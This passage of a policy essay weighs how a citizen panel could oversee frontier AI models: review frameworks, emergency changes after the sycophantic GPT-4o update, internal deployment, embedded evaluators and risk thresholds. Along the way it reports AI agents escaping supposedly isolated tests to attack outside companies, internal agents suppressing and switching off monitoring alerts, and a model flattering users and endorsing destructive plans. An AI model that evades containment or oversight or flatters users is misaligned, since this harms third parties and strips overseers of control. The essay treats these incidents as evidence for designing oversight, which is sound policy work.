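The framework that the June order called for could have answered these complaints. In late July the exact review process and the definition of a frontier model were still uncertain, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). On 3 August an official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was finished (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

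The White House framework for testing AI models was still secret on 10 September. By then, OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and its chief executive called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy helps large companies, since they have read the rules and most open-source developers have not.

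Officials have reasons to keep some of this secret. If they published their hacking tests, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which flaws interest the government. These risks justify hiding the test questions, but they are a weaker reason to hide how long a review lasts, which kinds of results cause concern, or how a company can appeal.

The White House has since put more weight on companies' own controls. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety policies, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a light regulatory approach. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards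 for internal controls by the end of January 2027. Those steps do not include government approval of each release.

### What caused the delays

A review can delay a release because someone has to test the model, because nobody has settled what the tests must show, or because the developer has to fix something. Setting criteria in advance would mainly reduce the time spent arguing over what the tests must show.

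That argument seems to have taken up much of Fable 5's time offline. Suppose the government had announced in May that it would suspend a model only if bypassing its safeguards gave attackers abilities they could not get from models already on sale. Officials could have repeated Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, probably within days, and Fable 5 would have stayed online if they had got the same results. Fable 5 would have failed a stricter criterion, such as never producing exploit code, but Anthropic would have known this before the launch and could have changed the model or delayed the launch.

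Anthropic says governments have no agreed standard for when to act on such findings. It has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating techniques that get around a model's safeguards. Ratings would depend on how much ability a technique adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack takes and how easily other people could find it.

Anthropic spent some of the 19 days training a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more requests that are harmless. It is unclear from Anthropic's account how many days this took, or whether a clear standard would have required the new filter.

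It is less clear that the government delayed GPT-5.6 much. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI planned two more weeks of testing by people before the launch, about as long as the limited release lasted. If OpenAI would have waited for those results anyway, the government's request delayed the public release very little, although it did let officials influence which companies got the model first.

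A review delays a release only by the time it continues after the developer has finished its own work. A 30-day review that starts when the developer has 14 days of testing left delays the release by 16 days, while one that starts 30 days before testing ends adds no delay. A panel could save companies a lot of time by starting early, though it would have to check that the model had not changed since the review began.

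Either episode would have left ample time for four days of hearings on one model, but a citizen panel would run short of time when several models were submitted together. If its only instruction were to approve models whose benefits justify their risks, the panel would also lack clear criteria, as the government did, and the first few companies to apply would have to guess what evidence would satisfy it.

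### The gene-therapy committee

Gene therapy is an older example of reviewers narrowing their work over time. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which advised the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had helped write the federal guidelines that the Cambridge review board started from in 1976. Most of the committee's members were scientists, and a minority came from fields such as law and ethics. In the early 1990s, the committee publicly reviewed every gene therapy trial proposed under those guidelines and recommended whether NIH should approve it.

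From the mid-1990s the committee concentrated on trials that raised new issues. In 1997 NIH gave up its power to approve trials and left that decision to the FDA, which already had to review them. The committee's public reviews became rarer still under rules from 2016. A local oversight body generally had to request a review, and the trial had to have an unusual feature, such as a gene delivery method never tried in people. NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials in 2019 because it said the review duplicated other oversight.

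The committee could safely let routine trials pass because the FDA still examined them. A citizen panel that reviewed only novel models would need a similar check, presumably an independent verifier that tested every release and could send doubtful ones to the panel. The committee had also seen many trials before it decided which features were routine, and a new panel would lack that experience.

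The gene-therapy example is less reassuring for AI because the change took about 25 years and the risks of a trial fall mainly on patients who have agreed to take part. An AI panel might have to decide within a year which abilities no longer need a hearing, and a mistake could endanger many people.

### Whether volume turns cases into rules

A heavy caseload seems to lead reviewers to rely on rules. Research ethics boards use a federal list to send low-risk studies to a single reviewer, and the gene-therapy committee limited itself to unusual trials. The US government's framework is weaker evidence of this, because the June order had called for it before officials suspended Fable 5 or limited GPT-5.6.

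Under the assumptions of the earlier comparison of panel time, setting criteria in advance starts to save time after five models. At nine models a month, the panel would reach that point in about 17 days. If it reviewed only models that take the lead on Epoch's index, it would need about eight months, and by then the criteria might be out of date. Restricting the panel to the largest advances therefore makes case-by-case approval practical and weakens the argument that criteria save time.

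The remaining releases often resemble one another. November's nine models belong to five families, so one hearing per family would take 20 days instead of 36. But a hearing for a whole family is already a form of category approval, and it would have to account for differences within the family. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, yet a panel could reasonably allow everyone to use Fable 5.2 and only approved security teams to use Mythos 5.2.

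Individual approvals can also build up into rules that nobody decided to write. If a panel has approved ten models whose filters stop 98% of attacks, the eleventh applicant will point to those decisions, and the panel will need a good reason to ask for 99%. This makes the panel more predictable, but a figure members accepted for one useful model may become the standard for much less useful ones.

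A panel that approves each model could reduce its caseload by reviewing its decisions once or twice a year and openly recording the conditions it kept imposing. The verifier would apply those conditions to ordinary releases, and the panel would consider only models that raised new issues. Most releases would then have to meet criteria set in advance, which the members had already tried out on real models.

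## How urgent changes to a released model would be approved

A panel that keeps up with new releases still has to deal with models it has already approved, because developers go on changing them. After releasing Heron, its developer could change:

- the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so that further training may affect its answers on any subject;
- the system instructions, a hidden text that the developer puts ahead of every conversation and can rewrite far faster than it can retrain the model;
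- the filters that block dangerous requests and answers;
- the tools the model can use, such as web search or laboratory equipment;
- access, meaning who may use the model and for what.

A released model can keep its name while its developer changes it. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and over the next year released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each with new training, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A panel that approved a model would therefore have to specify what its approval covered. If it covered only the exact weights, instructions and filters, the developer would have to apply again to correct one sentence of the instructions, but if it covered anything sold under the model's name, the developer could make the model far more capable without applying again.

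Sorting changes by their effect is more useful. A filter that blocks a newly discovered trick reduces danger, while connecting Heron to laboratory equipment adds capability. If the developer retrains Heron on users' ratings to make it friendlier, nobody knows what that does to its chemistry answers until someone tests them. One update can combine all three changes, so the developer's description is a poor guide to whether the update needs approval.

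### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI misjudged the effect of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began sending the update to users on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to VentureBeat (2025), the model praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans.

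By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it rewrote the system instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

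The update had passed OpenAI's checks. It did well on the standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update. It later called this decision "the wrong call" and promised to let behavioural faults block a launch even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

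OpenAI had set a written standard against sycophancy in advance but had not turned it into a launch test. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, has an entire section on avoiding sycophancy.

### What a panel would have done

Criteria set in advance would have stopped the update only if they covered flattery and the verifier had a test for it. A panel worried about nerve agents and cyberattacks might well have left flattery out. But the criteria would not have delayed the withdrawal, since the previous version had presumably met them.

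With category approval, the result would probably have been the same. The update made GPT-4o more flattering but did not move it into a more dangerous class, so OpenAI could have released and withdrawn it without seeking approval.

Case-by-case approval would have had a better chance of catching the fault if OpenAI had been required to apply. The company expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, so it probably would not have volunteered for a hearing. At a hearing, panel members could have talked to the model themselves. Recognising flattery takes no technical training, and lay people might have taken the testers' unease more seriously than OpenAI did. At four days per hearing, five updates to one model would have taken about 20 hearing days.

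If the law had required approval for every change, the withdrawal would have taken at least three days longer. Even if the panel had met on the Monday, four days of hearings would have lasted until Thursday, and the rollback would have finished on Friday instead of Tuesday. Sunday night's new instructions would also have had to wait for approval.

A law could exempt a return to an approved version from approval. That would have covered the rollback but not the rewritten instructions, which created a new combination. However, an older version may lack protection against an attack discovered since, and no exemption helps with downloaded models.

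### Immediate hazards in medical research

Other regulators have had to decide which changes can go ahead without approval. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2020) lets researchers change an approved study without waiting for their ethics board if the change is "necessary to eliminate apparent immediate hazards to the subject". For example, if a drug in a trial starts causing seizures, the doctor can stop giving it immediately.

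The change must have been necessary to remove an apparent immediate hazard. The word "apparent" presumably protects a doctor who acts sensibly on a danger that turns out not to exist. "Necessary" is stricter because it rules out improvements the researcher would just like to make at the same time.

The researcher must then explain the change to the ethics board, which still reviews it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison IRB, the university's ethics board, requires a report within five business days for studies of experimental devices and 14 for all others. The report must explain why the change could not wait. If the board decides that it could have waited, it may find that the researcher broke the rules. At Johns Hopkins Medicine, *103.9 Organization Policy on Review of Changes in Approved Research* (2025) also requires the board to decide whether the changed study is consistent with participants'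 continued welfare.

Trials of medical devices have more gradations, according to *Supplemental applications* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. To protect a participant in an emergency, a company may depart from its trial plan, but it must report this within five working days. The same deadline applies to notice of design changes that are not significant and respond to something the company learned during the trial. The company can report still smaller changes, such as minor rewording of the consent documents, in its annual report.

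For frontier models, the exception would have to cover hazards to anyone, because Heron's users are not the people a nerve agent would kill.

### Changes at a nuclear plant

Nuclear plants change constantly too, as operators replace pumps and rewrite procedures. Under a rule known as 10 CFR 50.59, an operator may make a change without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) unless the change would alter the technical specifications in its licence or meet any of eight criteria. The operator compares the change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its designers considered. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, it needs prior approval if the change would:

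- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or the consequences of an accident the report covers (two criteria);
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction in important safety equipment (two more);
- make possible a different type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result, from any the report covers (another two);
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
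- depart from the methods of analysis that the report used to show the plant was safe.

The operator applies this test itself. It must keep a written evaluation of why each change did not need approval and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. The operator's reason for making a change does not matter, so a repair that makes a new kind of accident possible needs approval just as an upgrade would.

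The last criterion would be especially useful for AI because a developer could otherwise make a change look harmless by switching to an easier test without permission.

But the rule depends on a thorough list of what can go wrong. Sycophancy was arguably a different type of accident from those OpenAI's launch tests covered, but OpenAI would have known to apply for approval only if it already suspected the problem. A safety case could serve the same purpose as the plant's report, though developers have far less experience of accidents to draw on when writing one.

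Small increases can also add up, because the operator compares each change with a report that already includes the earlier ones. The rule does not define "minimal" with a figure. If it meant 5%, ten successive changes could raise a risk by 63%:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

The boundary has moved over time. NRC (1999) describes a staff proposal to let operators make changes that increase risk only minimally, replacing an older test of whether a change raised an "unreviewed safety question". In July 2026 the NRC proposed loosening the rule again. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that operators could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. They could also change some methods of analysis without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for checking them. After decades of experience, regulators may have good grounds for trusting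 operators further, but a new panel on AI would have no such record.

### Plans for changing a medical device

The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices get approval for future changes along with the device itself. To do this, a company submits a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025), divides the plan into three parts. The company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one and what results would be good enough, and assesses the benefits and risks.

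The company can later make a change without a new application if the plan describes the change and the company follows the plan's procedure in making it. Even a change the plan describes does not qualify if it fails the plan's performance test. Selling a device after departing from the plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the product or seek a court order.

Two provisions in the U.S. Code would work well for frontier models. The FDA may approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the changes, so a company can't get a weak product approved by promising to improve it. A panel could likewise refuse to approve Heron on the promise of a better filter next spring. When a company seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an older one, it must use the version of the older device that the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan, which makes it harder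 for a series of small changes to lower the standard.

Change control plans suit routine updates better than emergencies, because a company can describe only the changes it foresees. But it can foresee some kinds of emergency response, such as withdrawing a tool. The table shows how each rule would apply, by analogy, to what OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

| OpenAI's action | Immediate-hazard exception | Nuclear rule | Change control plan |
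|---|---|---|---|
| The update | Prior approval, because there was no hazard to remove | OpenAI would decide, and would probably have gone ahead | Allowed if the plan described such retraining and the update passed the plan's tests |
| Sunday's new instructions | Allowed at once, with a report afterwards | Probably allowed, with a written evaluation | Allowed only if the plan covered them |
| The rollback | Allowed at once, with a report afterwards | Probably allowed, with a written evaluation | Probably allowed, as a return to an approved version |

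### An emergency procedure for a citizen panel

A panel could combine the speed of the ethics exception with the fixed comparison in device law. The deadlines here are illustrative, though the five-working-day deadline comes from device trials.

1. When the panel approves a model or sets criteria, it lists what the developer may do in an emergency without permission. The developer may withdraw the model, return to an approved version, tighten a filter, add a restriction to the system instructions, disconnect a tool or narrow access. It may not use the emergency route to release new weights, add tools, loosen filters or widen access.
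2. The developer acts as soon as it sees an apparent immediate hazard to anyone. If it fails to act, officials can order any step on the list.
3. The developer tells the verifier within 24 hours what it changed, and within five working days why the change could not wait. Officials who give an order must explain it by the same deadline.
4. Within 14 days, the verifier tests the changed model against the version that the panel or verifier last approved, however many emergency changes have come in between.
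5. The panel receives a summary of every emergency change at its next regular meeting, and holds a hearing on those that the verifier, the developer or affected users dispute.

This keeps officials within limits that citizens set in advance, as in the four-task division of AI governance. It would also have required the officials whose letter led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 to explain their concern, which the letter gave no details about.

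Lay members have a real role in the last step because even a change that reduces danger has drawbacks. A stricter filter on Heron might also block requests from toxicologists who treat poisoning. The verifier can count those requests, but deciding whether the extra safety is worth blocking them requires a value judgment. The panel could keep the filter, ask for a narrower one, or give hospitals separate access.

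An emergency change should not stay in force indefinitely without review. If nobody has reviewed it after, say, 60 days, suspending the affected part of the model would be safer than letting the change lapse, which would bring back the hazard. Suspension would also give the developer a reason to cooperate with the review.

### When a company labels an upgrade a fix

Suppose a user finds a phrasing that gets Heron to explain a step in making a nerve agent. The developer releases Heron 1.1 overnight as an emergency fix. The new version refuses requests phrased that way, but it has also been trained to plan experiments and connected to laboratory equipment, changes the developer had wanted to make for months.

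Heron 1.1 would not qualify for the emergency route, because it has new weights and a new tool. The rest of the update was also unnecessary, because the developer could have blocked the phrasing with a filter. If the developer released Heron 1.1 anyway, the panel could treat it as an unapproved release, much as the Wisconsin board may treat an unnecessary change as a breach. The developer would have to return to the old Heron with the phrasing blocked, and might lose the right to act first and report later.

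A company could instead spread the upgrade over several small fixes. Suppose Heron answers half of a 100-question chemistry test correctly. Chance alone typically moves such a score by about five points, so a verifier could easily miss a real gain of four. After five such fixes, the gain would be 20 points. A verifier that compared each version only with the one before could easily miss this gain, but it would be hard to miss in a comparison with the approved version.

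A fault that only retraining can remove is harder to deal with. The developer would have to switch off the affected function, or the whole model, until the verifier had tested the new weights. That is reasonable if Heron is helping people make weapons, but it would be disruptive if hospitals relied on the model and the fault was minor. The panel could let the verifier approve retrained weights within a few days if no score for a dangerous ability had risen. This would let some improvements through alongside the repair, which seems acceptable if they don't add to the danger.

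If a company risked punishment whenever it misjudged a hazard, its lawyers might advise it to delay an urgent change while people came to harm. The panel could penalize only late reports and changes outside the permitted list, and excuse a company that withdrew a model over a false alarm.

None of this would have stopped the original GPT-4o update, because OpenAI presented it as an ordinary improvement and apparently believed it was. To catch such cases, the panel would need a separate rule requiring developers to send retrained weights to the verifier before release, even when they expect the effect to be small. The verifier would have to test the finished version, since OpenAI's changes had looked harmless one at a time. It would still need a test for flattery.

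## Whether a panel could govern models used only inside the developer

A rule that sends retrained weights to a verifier before release does not cover a model that only the developer's own staff and systems use. Heron's developer might use it internally for months before applying to release it. A panel that decides on releases would learn about that use afterwards, if at all.

### Why the newest models go to work inside first

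In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for the testing organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) explain why the period when a new model exists only inside the company matters. One of the most valuable ways the company can use the model is to do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive. That brings the next model sooner, so whoever is ahead tends to get further ahead. Eventually the company may decide that its best model is worth more as a private research tool than as a product, and release less.

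The report describes two risks. A model that secretly pursues its own aims could help build its successors and gain resources without anyone noticing. Or the model could do exactly what the company wants, and the company could gather economic and political power that no government anticipates.

The first part of the argument has held up well, at least by the companies' own figures. Google said in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research and development Claude led. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive put the AI-written share of its code at about 90% in 2025. The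 company's figures therefore probably don't all count the same thing.

The prediction that companies will release fewer models has not come true so far. Developers released nine models in ten days in November 2026, and they need the revenue from releases. But a panel that only approves models for public release would not govern their use inside the developer before then, even if every model eventually reaches the public.

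The model used internally may also differ from the one a verifier later tests. Kwon and Casper point out that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that developers may let a model change the company's code, start training runs or direct other models. Heron's filter is part of the planned public version. The company's staff could be using Heron without it, and the panel's later debate about whether the filter is good enough would not affect that use.

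### What happened before release in 2026

Three disclosures in July 2026 showed that a model can cause harm, or risk causing it, before release. In one, OpenAI described the long-task model it had paused after staff ran into new kinds of failure. Outsiders learned of the pause from OpenAI, after it had restored limited access.

OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in a supposedly isolated environment when they escaped and attacked another company, Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI announced this the next day, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. The first public warning therefore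 came from the victim. If the agents had broken into a less watchful company, or had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the public might have learned of the attack much later.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including an internal one, had broken into three outside organisations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that the models had reached the internet from cybersecurity tests meant to be sealed off. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests. The earliest incident was in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Anthropic may have been unaware of the problem for much of that time, rather than slow to report it.

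Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests and later resumed some under stricter rules. According to Info-Tech Research Group (2026), testers must now block internet access by default and keep passwords and other credentials outside the test environment. A panel could have required both precautions years earlier, because neither depends on knowing what a new model can do.

In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November, calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replies that every major developer has the same problem and that it has published detailed reports on the incidents. No court has ruled on the claims.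 Bonta also says, according to Associated Press, that outsiders cannot tell how far the problem extends, and he seems to be right.

### What the law makes developers reveal

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, goes further than most laws because it names internal use explicitly. Kwon and Casper compared it with three other texts as they stood in January 2026:

| Text | Whether it covers internal use | What officials learn | What they may miss |
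|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but it does not define key words such as "extensively" | Confidential risk summaries every quarter; incidents within 15 days | The test data behind the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined words | Similar summaries; incidents within 72 hours; the names of the developers | The test data, and reports from staff, whom the act does not protect as whistleblowers |
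| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Apparently, if a company puts a system into service for its "own use", with an exception for systems built and used solely for scientific research | The company's general safety framework; serious incidents | The detailed report on a model, which is due only when the company places it on the market |
| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Not for enforcement, which begins at release | Code, data and weights, if they ask | Any company they don't already know to ask about |

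Quarterly summaries are slow for this purpose. If Heron's developer began using it the day after filing a summary, California would learn of it about three months later. A model typically leads Epoch AI's capability index for about seven weeks, so the summary could easily describe a model the company had already replaced.

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper by Ziosi and a dozen others, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before anyone writes stricter rules. In its account, companies design and disclose their own precautions, and government bodies check the claims. Kwon and Casper, however, found no independent means of verification in the law. *Trust but Verify* also accepts that California needs to strengthen its capacity for outside assessment and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

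The FRONTIER Act's verifiers and emergency orders would cover models used only inside a company. The July text came out just as the Hugging Face attack became known. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing to add language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

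The closest thing to an inspector today is an embedded evaluator, an outside researcher who works inside the developer for weeks or months. Anthropic and OpenAI have acted very differently on their September pledges of employee-like access.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, says that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can insist on narrow redactions, and METR may dispute these in public without revealing what the company removed. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons,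 needs permission to publish.

OpenAI signed up four organisations on 16 November, with tighter terms:

- Apollo Research has six people inside for four months, and its work covers internal deployment directly (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.
- Transluce has six weeks from early December, with access to at least one internal-only model. It may not publish results about internal-only models, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
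- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.
- Goodfire will study the insides of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not met its chief executive's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with staff OpenAI has not pre-approved. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, OpenAI answers that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the access.

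For a citizen panel, Transluce's publishing restriction is the most serious, because Transluce cannot speak publicly about the models that approval before release would never cover.

Outside reviewers have still been useful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the danger from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during that period. The assessment covered a fixed period and was not prompted by a release, which is how an inspector of internal use would have to work. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor internal agents at Anthropic, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR reports new weaknesses at both companies.

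Reviewers have also criticized what they were shown. In May, METR (2026) publicly found that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey it relied on had too few respondents and badly framed questions.

Outside reviewers' limited capacity is a bigger problem than any lack of courage. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than people (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)). Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the officials whom bank regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic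 grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of practice behind them, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Bank examiners also work for the state, and the bank does not choose them.

### Approving internal models one at a time

A panel that approves models case by case has to know about each case. Releases are public, but only the company knows when it has started using a model internally. The law could require companies to apply for approval of internal use, and a suitable time for OpenAI to apply would be during its existing review before employees may use a model.

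After that moment, it gets harder to say what the panel has approved. Companies can continuously retrain internal models on their own data and connect them to other systems, without releasing a new version that customers would notice. A panel that approved Heron for writing code in March might find in June that the model was also designing experiments for its successor. If each change needed a hearing, the panel would face far more cases than it does with releases, and nearly all the evidence would be secret.

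Approval before internal use would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing, because the panel would have wanted the results of such tests before it voted. Requiring approval before the tests themselves would mean asking citizens to approve individual experiments.

Category approval works better here than it does for releases, provided the categories describe what a model may do inside the company. The panel could allow any model to draft code that a person reads before using it, and require special permission before any model starts a training run on its own. An inspector can check these permissions in the company's access records without measuring the model's capabilities. Permissions would not stop a model that finds a way around them, as some of OpenAI's agents got around their monitoring.

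Criteria set in advance are the natural choice for internal use because they apply to conduct the panel will never see, but a developer can break them without knowing it. OpenAI thought its test environment was isolated, so if a panel had already written "developers must isolate dangerous tests", the company would have believed it was complying. The rule would have helped only if someone had tried to break out of the environment before the agents did.

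### A panel that sets duties and hears from inspectors

A workable design would give the panel authority over what companies must report and how they must contain their models, and give inspectors the job of finding out whether they do. The panel might require each developer to:

- notify the inspectors before a model more capable than any it has released gets access to its code or computers;
- let an outsider try to escape from a test environment before running dangerous tests in it;
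- keep records of what its agents do in a place where the agents cannot alter them;
- report any escape, or any attack on an outsider, within 72 hours.

The third duty resembles the mandatory disclosure of agents' action records that Hugging Face called for after the attack (Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026)). The panel could add a regular report on the subjects in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*: what a developer's internal incidents reveal, whether its agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up its research.

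Experts would draft most of this, but some of the choices are about values. Panel members could decide how soon the public must hear about an incident when early disclosure might help attackers, and how much of the work of building a successor a company may give to a model without human review. They could also consider whether a company may keep a far more capable model to itself for a year, the second danger that Stix and colleagues describe. Tests can't settle that question, and neither the company nor its rivals can judge it impartially.

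The inspectors could be modelled on those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who, Kwon and Casper note, are stationed at nuclear facilities with real-time access to monitoring data. A reactor inspector knows which temperatures and pressures matter, and nobody has an equivalent list for an AI laboratory, but the arrangement would still transfer. The state would choose the inspectors and pay them from a levy on developers. They could speak to any employee, read internal messages and examine models that the company never plans to release.

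They could not look at everything. Suppose a developer runs 40 internal systems, one of which breaks the rules, and the inspectors examine six at random each quarter. They have a 15% chance of picking the bad one in any quarter, and over a year the chance is

1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 48%

If breaking the rules for that year is worth $100 million to the company, the fine would have to exceed about $210 million for compliance to be more profitable. This calculation uses invented inputs and assumes that all 40 systems are on the inspectors' list. To find a system the company has left off, inspectors would need records of how the company uses its computing power, or an employee willing to tell them.

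The panel would receive the inspectors' findings perhaps four times a year, and immediately after a serious incident. Most members would not have security clearance, so they would read a version without dangerous details or trade secrets. Someone on the panel's own staff with clearance could read the full report and tell them whether the missing passages change its conclusions. The members could then tighten a duty, send the inspectors back to check something, or ask officials to use their emergency powers. They would not have to make day-to-day decisions about whether a particular model may stay in use.

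Developers can reasonably object that each additional person with access is another way for secrets to get out. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an inspectorate covering every developer would be a much more attractive target.

A duty to report could also discourage a company from looking for incidents. California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own published findings about agents that disabled monitoring, and other companies' lawyers have probably noticed that such findings can be used against them. The panel could recommend lower penalties for incidents that a company finds and reports promptly, and much higher ones for those it hides. The leniency should apply only to fines, so that it doesn't reduce compensation for victims such as Hugging Face.

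The panel would still know only what the inspectors chose to tell it, and inspectors who hope to work for a developer later may report on that developer too favorably. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods for assessors, and a public inspectorate would need stricter ones. Letting employees write to the panel directly would also help, as long as the law protected them for doing so.

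## Who turns a citizen panel's risk limit into technical tests

A developer's duty to report an escape within 72 hours specifies what inspectors should check, but a limit on risk does not. Suppose a panel agrees that Heron must not add more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of a chemical attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Members can understand, debate and vote on this limit, but engineers can't test it directly. Someone has to choose an experiment to use as a proxy and decide which result counts as a failure. Whoever makes those choices may end up with as much influence over Heron's release as the panel.

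### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

The panel's sentence is a risk threshold, whereas developers mostly use capability thresholds, which describe abilities rather than harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using the first kind to help set the second, in three steps:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Build risk models, which trace the paths from a model's abilities to harm. For Heron, one path runs from a useful answer, through making the agent, to releasing it in a crowd.
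3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. That level becomes the capability threshold.

The main reason to start with risk is that capabilities matter only because of the harm they may cause. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to estimate its risk first and then declare the result acceptable. And because deaths can be compared across causes, a panel can check that it is equally strict about chemical attacks and cyberattacks.

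But Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have the intelligence about attackers. A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. That is sensible, but someone then has to weigh the risk estimate against other considerations, and a panel that accepts the advice should specify who does this.

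The translator would also have to fill gaps in the sentence about Heron, such as how many kinds of attack share the limit. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same overall. If a panel allowed one in 10,000 each for chemical, biological and cyber attacks, it would accept a total risk of about three in 10,000, perhaps without noticing.

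Someone must also decide whether to compare Heron's risk with that of rival models or with a world without AI. If companies all compare their models with each other's, each could report a small increase in risk while the total keeps growing.

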